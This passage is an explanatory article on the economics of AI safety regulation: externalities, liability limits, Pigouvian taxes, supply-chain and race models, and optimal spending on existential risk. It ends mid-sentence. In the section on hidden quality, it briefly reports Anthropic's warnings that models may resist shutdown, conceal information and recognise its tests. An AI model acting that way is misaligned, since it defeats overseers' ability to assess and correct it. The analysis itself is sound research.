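# Does government correction of market failures improve AI safety?

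## What the question asks and how an answer is judged

In AI safety, government correction of market failures means using taxes, liability, inspection or binding rules to make AI companies take more account of harm to other people. The companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Economists developed the case for intervention long ago with air and river pollution in mind. Whether it applies to AI is an open question, because companies may have their own reasons to be careful, and because governments also make mistakes, face pressure from lobbyists and have their own aims.

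### A developer decides whether to wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no security incident had forced the change. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also made a separate decision to pause the general release of new models. In September, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest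 model over security concerns* that OpenAI was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

Safety investment includes delay, as well as the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends to make harm from its models less likely. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. All of this uses people and machines that could have gone into a more capable product. It is hard to tell from outside how much the company gives up. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays", yet the shares closed 15.9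 percent higher on the day of the announcement. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Suppose the six weeks cost Anthropic $4 billion in profit and lower the chance of a disaster causing $10 trillion of damage by one in a thousand. (All three figures are invented.) Expected harm, the chance of an event multiplied by its size, then falls by $10 billion, so the world gains more than twice what the company pays. The owners can lose at most everything they own in the company, which Scripps News valued at around $1.3 trillion. A thousandth of that is $1.3 billion, so they would pay $4 billion to reduce their own expected loss by at most $1.3 billion.

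The gap arises in very large disasters. If an accident did $500 billion of damage and still ruined the company, the owners would have more to lose than the victims, and self-interest alone might make them careful enough. Beyond that size, the victims also could not collect much afterwards. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments held by Anthropic at the end of June 2026. The stock market listing in November raised another $81 billion. Together, these would cover about 2% of a $10 trillion loss. Insurance might not cover the rest, as Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

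Economists call this kind of harm an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people not party to it and that its price does not reflect. A market failure occurs when voluntary exchange leaves available gains unrealised. In the example, the people at risk would gain by paying Anthropic its $4 billion to wait, because waiting is worth far more than that to them. But several billion people cannot organise to make the offer.

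Externalities can also be positive. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that an inventor captures only part of the value of a breakthrough, so an unregulated market may produce both too little innovation and too little safety. They ask regulators to specify which market failure they mean to correct. Competition already produces some safety, because customers who buy a coding assistant want one that follows their instructions, and developers compete to supply it. Any market failure would be in the supply of safety that protects people other than the buyer.

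The term "frontier developer" needs a more precise definition in a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill that failed in 2026 used the same threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

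### When a change counts as an improvement

Economists use two tests. Under the Pareto test, a change is an improvement if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any safety rule passes this test on its own. A law that forced Anthropic to delay a new model by six weeks would cost its shareholders money and leave its customers with an older model for that time, so it would pass only if somebody compensated all of them.

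The weaker test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that total gains exceed total losses, so that the winners could compensate the losers even if they never do. Governments that use cost-benefit analysis rely on something like it, and it is the test that matters most here. Its drawback is that it ignores who bears the losses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If slower AI means slower medicine, some patients will be harmed for the sake of other people's safety, and slowing AI would still pass the test as long as total gains exceeded total losses.

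Applied to a rule for frontier developers, the test becomes a comparison with the status quo, meaning the arrangements in force in December 2026. Write *L*₀ for the expected harm from AI under the status quo and *L*₁ for the expected harm under the rule. The rule is better if

$$L_0 - L_1 > C + B + E + M$$

where *C* is what developers spend to comply, *B* is the value of the benefits that the rule removes or delays even when it works as intended, *E* is the cost of enforcement, and *M* is the cost of mistakes.

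*M* has to be defined carefully to avoid counting the same loss twice. If a regulator stops a safe model, the lost benefits belong in *M*. If it clears a dangerous one, the mistake shrinks the left-hand side, because the rule prevents less harm than its designers hoped. A rule can even push *L*₁ above *L*₀, for instance if work moves to a less careful competitor, or if the rule blocks research that would have made models safer. Bryan and Teodoridis worried in 2024 that a cap on model size would block such progress, because they saw growing evidence that more complex models might be easier to align.

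If a rule costs a total of $4 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of the $10 trillion disaster described earlier, it is worth having only if the yearly chance of that disaster under the status quo is above 0.4 percent. The rule prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year if the chance is 1 percent, but only $1 billion if it is 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured the true chance, so people who agree on everything else about a rule can still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Human extinction is even harder to assess because there is no agreed monetary value for it, and anyone who enters a large enough number can make almost any rule pass a cost-benefit test.

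The comparison also has to be between real markets and real governments. A government failure is a case in which public intervention leaves people worse off than an available alternative, including no intervention. In 1964 the economist Ronald Coase complained that his colleagues had a category for market failure but none for government failure, and Harold Demsetz later criticized the habit of comparing real markets with an ideal government. A proof that developers spend too little on safety therefore shows that there is room for improvement, but not that a legislature with the knowledge, staff and lobbyists it actually has will bring it about. As an example of the limits of legislators' knowledge, Bryan and Teodoridis note that the 2021 first draft of the European Union's AI Act ran to over 100 pages and never used the words "large language model".

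The comparison should likewise use developers as they are, under the commercial pressure they face, and should not assume that every one of them will delay a model whenever delay is wise. Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

### The possible corrections and the status quo

Most proposals are versions of seven instruments, or mixtures of them:

- A safety floor is a legal minimum of safety investment or safety performance.
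- A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others.
- Liability makes a developer pay, through the courts, for harm that has already happened.
- Compulsory insurance obliges a developer to hold cover, so that an insurer puts a price on the risk beforehand.
- Audits send independent inspectors to check what a developer does against the law or against its own promises.
- A subsidy for safety research pays for work whose results every developer can use.
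- A limit on the pace of development caps computing power, or imposes a wait before training or release.

Whether liability or advance restrictions are preferable is disputed. Bryan and Teodoridis read the theoretical literature as substantially favoring liability when a technology's path is uncertain, and would keep restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on speed. He wants this in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses that passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The choice depends largely on the size of the harm, because liability disciplines a company only if it will still be there to pay, and the figure of two cents on the dollar above suggests that it will not be after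 the worst disasters.

Frontier developers already work under some regulation, so the practical choice is whether to add to the present rules, change them or take some away. People injured by a product can sue under ordinary liability law. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie explains that since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. New York's RAISE Act starts only in January 2027 and the annual audits in Illinois in 2028, so neither is part of the present rules. The European Union has its AI Act. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 2 December, Keith (2026) still wrote of "the absence of comprehensive federal legislation"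 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) observe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the new Congress will do about that.

### What evidence can show about a rare catastrophe

The harm that matters most in the comparison is one that has not happened, and this limits every kind of evidence.

Economic theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, if developers bear only part of the harm they cause and lose business to competitors when they delay, they will spend too little on safety, and a particular tax would correct this. A formal model can also show that a policy would backfire. It cannot provide the yearly probability of a disaster, and its conclusions are reliable only to the extent that its assumptions about how developers and officials behave are accurate.

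In a randomised trial, researchers assign inspections or audits to some firms at random and compare those firms with the rest. No other method is as good at separating a rule's effect from other influences. But trials need outcomes that happen often, such as workplace injuries. To detect a fall in the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to half a percent by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 4,700 developer-years in each group, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A trial can still show whether inspection changes conduct and whether inspectors report what they find.

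Older industries such as nuclear power and aviation have had catastrophes and decades of regulation, but nobody assigned their safety rules at random. Governments often tighten safety law just after an accident, when firms are becoming more careful anyway, and technology improves under both strict and lax rules. Judging the effect of aviation regulation therefore requires a guess about what flying would have been like without it, and applying the result to AI models requires a second guess.

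Direct observation of frontier developers and the governments that oversee them at least concerns the right companies, but the record is short, and an absence of catastrophes proves little. If five developers each went four years without a catastrophe, those 20 developer-years would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly chance of catastrophe of nearly 14 percent for each developer. Observers therefore have to look instead at conduct, such as delays, test results, incidents and broken promises. Even conduct can be hard to observe. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause of November 2026 took place, given that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one.

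Developers' conduct is also only indirect evidence of safety. A study can find that audits make a developer test its models more thoroughly without showing how much less likely a catastrophe has become. That reduction can only be estimated from theory and judgement, and a small error in the estimate can change the answer, as the break-even figure of 0.4 percent showed.

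## Economic theory: why a developer may spend too little on safety

The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou set out the standard argument for correcting externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw out sparks that burn the woods beside the line. The railway counts coal and wages as costs but ignores the trees because they belong to somebody else, so it has too little reason to fit spark guards. Pigou proposed taxing such activities so that whoever makes the decision bears the whole cost. Once the railway has to pay for the trees, it will fit a guard whenever the guard costs less than the trees it would save. The government needs to know what the trees are worth, but it can leave decisions about the engines to the railway.

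### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause an accident doing $50 billion of damage. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If it spends nothing on safety, the chance of the accident is 10 percent, and each extra million dollars removes about 1 percent of whatever risk remains. With safety spending *s* in millions of dollars, the probability is

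$$p(s) = 0.10\,e^{-s/100}$$

Suppose also that the developer would bear only 10 percent of the damage, or $5,000 million. It then chooses *s* to minimise its own expected cost:

$$s + 5{,}000 \times 0.10\,e^{-s/100} = s + 500\,e^{-s/100}$$

The developer keeps spending until another $1 million reduces its expected losses by exactly $1 million. At that point, 5*e*^(−*s*/100) = 1, so *s* = 100 ln 5, or about $161 million, which leaves a 2 percent chance of the accident.

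Someone who cared equally about everyone's losses would count all $50,000 million and minimise *s* + 5,000*e*^(−*s*/100). The minimum is where 50*e*^(−*s*/100) = 1, so *s* = 100 ln 50, or about $391 million.

| | Developer's choice | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $161m | $391m |
| Chance of the accident | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm | $1,000m | $100m |
| Total expected cost | $1,161m | $491m |

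Perfect correction would therefore cost $230 million in extra safety spending, prevent $900 million of expected harm and leave a net gain of $670 million. The developer stops at $161 million because, although its next million would reduce expected harm by about $10 million, $9 million of that benefit would go to other people.

A Pigouvian tax would charge the developer for the 90 percent of expected harm that falls on others. The tax would be $900 million at a 2 percent risk and $90 million at 0.2 percent, and the developer would respond by spending $391 million on safety. Its own expected costs would rise from $261 million to $491 million, while everyone else would gain $900 million, counting the tax revenue. The tax passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because this gain exceeds the developer's loss, but it fails the Pareto test because the developer is worse off.

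The tax authority would have to know *p*(*s*) to calculate that bill, though, and nobody knows it for a frontier model. A court that makes the developer pay after an accident only has to measure the damage, but the developer must be able to pay.

### Why the developer might bear so little

A company can't lose more than it has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit, known as the judgment-proof problem, in 1986. If the developer in the example owns $5 billion, it bears at most 10 percent of a $50 billion accident, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. It also has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $50 billion or $500 billion. At $500 billion, it would still spend $161 million on safety, while the optimal amount would rise to $621 million. The gain from perfect correction would rise to about $9.4 billion.

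Anthropic is much richer than this invented company, so it may not be judgment-proof for a $50 billion accident. But the victims would compete with other creditors for its money. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims would generally have the same priority as unsecured suppliers. After human extinction there would be no claims at all, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically.

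Safety knowledge causes a separate problem because it is largely a public good. One developer's use of a discovery doesn't reduce its availability to others, and nobody can easily stop them from using it after publication. Suppose a $100 million research project would lower expected losses by $60 million at each of five developers. The project is worth $300 million, but none of the five would pay for it alone, even if each bore all the harm from its own models. So even a perfect Pigouvian tax on accidents would leave such research underfunded, and fixing that would take a subsidy or joint funding. The shortfall is smaller for research that also improves a product, since the developer can earn money from the improvement, but this overlap makes subsidies harder to target. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is hard to distinguish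 from capabilities research and that legitimate safety work can advance both.

Buyers can't easily see how safe a model is. If two models look the same but one developer has spent $200 million more on safety, customers have no reason to pay more for its model. George Akerlof showed in 1970, with used cars as his example, how hidden quality can drive better goods out of a market. An AI developer may not know how safe its own model is either. According to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models may recognise its tests, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Better information would still do little for people other than the buyer.

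### What makes developers careful without a rule

The case for intervention depends heavily on the assumption that the developer bears 10 percent of the harm. If it bore half, it would spend $322 million on safety without any regulation, and the gain from perfect correction would fall from $670 million to $31 million, an amount that a clumsy regulator could easily waste.

There are reasons to think that developers bear a good deal of the losses when their models cause harm. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over such harm, according to CBS News. Customers can also leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so an accident that drove them away would have been very expensive. Anthropic says in its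 prospectus that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, although Business Today reports that the company also called the returns on its safety investments unclear. Both can be true, because customers punish the failures that hurt them but may never notice other failures.

Another objection is that an AI that kills everyone would also kill the people who built it, so a well-informed developer would seem to have every reason to avoid the risk. On this view, the main problem is that nobody can foresee what AI will do over several decades, and the remedy is to study the risk, because a tax would not give developers the knowledge they lack.

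Ignorance surely matters, but even developers who understand the risk would bear only a small share of the harm. Each person who works on AI stands to lose one life, and Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are fewer than one in a million of the people at risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth $100,000. Shares in a company worth over $1 trillion can bring an employee far more than that. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks named commercial pressure as one reason why companies keep developing AI despite the risk. Companies may also expect a rival to build the same technology if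 they stop.

AI's benefits also spill over to others. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI is similar, its net externality could be positive, and a government might want more AI to be developed sooner.

For many kinds of safety investment, this makes no difference. Vaccines greatly benefit people other than their makers, and preventing contaminated batches is still worthwhile. Delay is different because it also imposes costs on outsiders. Suppose the developer in the example can reduce risk only by waiting, and each dollar that waiting costs the developer costs other people another $9. The developer then bears 10 percent of the harm and 10 percent of the cost of waiting, so its $161 million is the right amount. If it bore an even smaller share of the cost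 of waiting, it would wait too long. Nordhaus's 2 percent is weak evidence that this would happen, because he counted benefits over many years. A six-week delay by one developer postpones only a few of those benefits, and customers can use a rival's model in the meantime.

In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones examined the tradeoff between economic growth from AI and existential risk. In an example the newsletter Platypus Economics uses to explain the paper, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of existential catastrophe. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if they survived, but the chance of a catastrophe by then would be one in three. Someone whose wellbeing rises by the same amount with every 10 percent increase in income would accept this tradeoff, while someone for whom extra wealth eventually stops mattering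 much would refuse it unless AI also cured enough diseases to make up for the danger.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much lower acceptable risk. Their baseline assumes growth of 30 percent a year and greater risk aversion. On those assumptions, society should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. Whether the net externality is positive or negative therefore depends partly on how much people value becoming very rich, which testing AI models cannot determine.

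### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

Frontier developers sell much of their output to other businesses, which have their own reasons to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and at least two competing firms that build it into their products, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it separately over a fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears any penalty or loss of reputation. The provider loses nothing directly, and it cares about safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

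An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the provider's safety data, *k* is the agency's own, and *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training. The size of *b* determines how much accidents cost when training is poor, and β how fast more data lowers that cost. The provider's data is general, so only part of it carries over to selling holidays, which ρ (between 0 and 1) captures. The agency's best choice is

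$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho}), \qquad k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where λ is the price of data and *A* is the amount by which the agency's profit rises when its unit cost falls. In other words, each agency has a target, *k*ₘ, and tops up whatever the provider supplies. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but the total never falls.

Competition raises the agencies' investment above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing from customers switching. With three agencies selling fairly similar holidays (a similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas give a target 53 percent above the industry's optimum. Adding competitors does not always make products safer, because each new rival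 also reduces profits. In the model, an agency's target falls as the number of agencies grows.

Tsoy also finds that fierce competition can push the agencies' level of safety above the one that maximises "market welfare", the sum of profits and the value consumers get from the product. But market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so this result can't show that the agencies protect the public enough. In an appendix, Tsoy includes this harm, which raises the best level of safety if training can remove most of the harm. But including it can also lower the best level, because a safer model is cheaper to use, and wider use brings more accidents.

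The provider, in contrast, may invest too little. Its safety training helps every agency, but bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. The provider trains on about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry if ρ is 0.5, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and agencies pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves. The agencies would pay the provider together to do more, but each bargains with it separately, so the public good problem recurs within a single supply chain.

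Tsoy then adds regulation. A safety floor for the agencies raises total safety only if it lies above their target. A floor for the provider also raises safety, and a moderate one always increases both industry profit and market welfare as long as the agencies still invest something themselves. If either floor is too strict, the agencies may abandon the model or the provider may leave the market. Higher fines for accidents increase safety but reduce profits, which could slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety and profits but need public money. They should go to the agencies if the agencies do their own safety training, and otherwise to the provider. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

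All these results assume perfect enforcement, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The model covers errors common enough for a business to notice in its accounts, and it gives a good reason to expect some care to prevent them without regulation. A catastrophe that mostly kills strangers would give the agencies no such signal.

### How much society should be willing to pay

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) covers the risk that Tsoy omits. It starts from the same $10 million value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million and save one life on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than US output per person in a year.

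The question is how much of that risk money can remove. In Jones's model a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for a period of *T* years, at the end of which extinction either happens or doesn't. If *x* is the spending, the probability of extinction is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. The best share of income to spend, *σ*, then satisfies

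$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

The three factors are the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent increase in spending (η), the risk itself (δ), and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption (*V*). Jones puts *V* at about 180 by dividing a $10 million value of life by yearly consumption of $56,000. He sets the other two deliberately low, at 0.01 each, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

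His baseline has a ten-year period, a 1 percent risk and no weight on future generations. Money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The answer changes a good deal when he varies these numbers one at a time:

| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
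| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is enough to make the best level of spending zero.

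Other economists who use similar methods also find that large spending is justified. Growiec and Prettner find that society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate even a risk of about 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, even if governments give no special weight to the distant future. Their agreement adds only limited support, since they all multiply a small probability by a very large value.

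Actual spending is far lower, though nobody has measured it well. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that the world spent between $700 million and $1.25 billion in 2025, of which frontier developers spent $400 million to $700 million. The estimate is rough, comes from a little-known website, and is probably out of date. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* reports that, according to Anthropic, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives the company's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion. If 6 percent of that total went to safety, which is probably an overestimate, Anthropic would have spent about $540 million on safety in six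 months, before salaries.

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is at least 250 times the EA Crux Project's worldwide total, and it would still be about 60 times the true total if that is now $5 billion. So the conclusion that society spends less than Jones recommends holds even if the spending figures are far too low.

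The argument is much more vulnerable to errors about how much risk the extra spending would remove. Nobody knows whether a hundredfold increase in safety research would remove half of the risk or almost none, and there might not be enough capable researchers to hire. Gan calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 14 percent. But Gan assumed both the 25 percent and the rate at which research lowers it, and describes the result as a conditional scenario.

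Jones's model also has a single decision-maker who counts every life, so it doesn't show how companies or governments would behave. He writes only in his conclusion that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient". He also asks there whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to pay for safety research. He has since gone on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Platypus Economics, whose author is a friend of his, points out that both papers predate the move. Jones published his equations and parameters, so readers who distrust his choices can substitute their own.

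## Economic theory: what competition between developers adds

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in the model has some level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and a disaster is more likely if that team gave up more safety. Extra teams raise the danger, because each must take more risk to have a chance of winning. The danger also rises when teams know how capable their rivals are. Each team decides only once, so no team can reward a rival for slowing down.

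Competition made Tsoy's travel agencies more careful, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise predicts that it will lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But the article argues that frontier developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The race models are about such catastrophes.

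### Two reasons to go too fast

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why competing developers hurry. Each developer counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin all of them, and a developer that waits may lose first place.

In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put toward making its models more capable. A larger share gets it to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes about 64 percent of the danger at every later stage. One developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A developer that finishes a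 year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, instead of 33 percent.

The probability of catastrophe is $P = 1 - e^{-H}$, where *H* is the monthly risks added together. Suppose that *H* would fall by *V* if all three developers waited another month. If only one waits, *H* falls by a third of *V*, because the other two keep producing their share of the danger. Waiting costs that developer 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning get worse. It therefore waits only if

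$$\frac{V}{3} \ge 0.0025 + 0.025, \quad\text{or}\quad V \ge 0.0825$$

Under a common rule, all three developers wait, so none falls behind the others. The month's wait is then worthwhile if *V* is at least 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
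| They race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 16 and 37 months follow from Gan's formula for the finishing date.)

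The common rule nearly stops capability research for several years while safety research continues. Three selfish companies would choose the same rule if they could bind one another, because the model includes only the companies' own stakes. Including the public's losses would favour going slower, and including what consumers gain from better AI would favour going faster.

The share of the problem that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the other cause, which is that developers ignore part of the hazard their research adds. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it once each developer already has to count all the hazard from its own research closes only 39 percent. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a developer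 that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the speed of the race, setting the research share at 50 percent and then working out how strong the contest must be to explain it. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 percent, but the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, the model no longer fits, because impatience and the uncounted hazard alone would push developers past the assumed speed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although they didn't ask about a takeoff this fast.

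These conclusions also depend on how productive safety research is. If developers learned nothing from it, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow developers down.

### Safety rules that leave the pace free

The table seems to show that a safety floor achieves little unless the law also limits speed. When all three developers must devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, they put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on pace lowers it to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which covers safety audits but not speed, not to slow the race.

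A fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent is very large by the standards of other safety policies. It looks small only compared with the effect of a rule that delays AI by more than four years. If legislators would tolerate at most one year of delay, a limit on pace leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, not much better than the safety floor.

The model probably also exaggerates how far developers would speed up. Developers that put 25 percent into safety and 75 percent into research have nothing left for customers. This doesn't lower their payoff in Gan's model, which leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, but a real company with cloud computing bills to pay could hardly switch off its products. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, developers still speed up, but this cancels only 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

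A Pigouvian tax also lets developers choose their own pace. The row in which each developer counts all the hazard from its own research shows roughly what such a tax would do if it covered only the losses of rival developers. The risk in that row is 33 percent, well below the risk under the one-year limit on pace. As before, the tax authority would have to know the hazard.

The kind of minimum the law sets also matters. A developer that has met a minimum for safety spending can go as fast as it likes, but a minimum for safety performance can stop it, if it may not train a stronger model until assessors accept that the risk is low enough. The AI Futures Project has proposed a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, and guesses that this would cut the 75 percent to about 40. Because a strict performance standard itself limits pace, the claim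 that safety rules do little without a limit on pace holds, at most, for rules about spending and procedure.

### One careful developer, and the number of rivals

If one of the three developers alone slows to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint by a single company in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that when a company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In both models, rivals respond to a large slowdown by slowing down themselves, but Gan finds that they may speed up in response to a small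 one if the prize is small compared with the rest of the company's value.

In both models, more developers also mean more danger. Gan puts the risk at 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five, so a merger of two out of three would lower the risk about as much as the 25 percent safety floor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of companies, above which companies keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI (artificial general intelligence) to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

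Their model also implies that a cap on computing power could raise the danger in an industry with only a few developers. In the model, more resources per company always speed up AI, but when there are few companies they can also make it safer, because developers then have room for safety work as well. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The models leave out most of the harm a merger would do to customers through higher prices and less choice.

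### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter anyone

It seems natural that companies would stop racing once the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is wrong when everyone suffers the disaster equally. Let *V* be the value of the AI to whoever deploys it first, *I* the cost of the investment, π the probability that the AI is safe, and *D* each side's loss if it isn't. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

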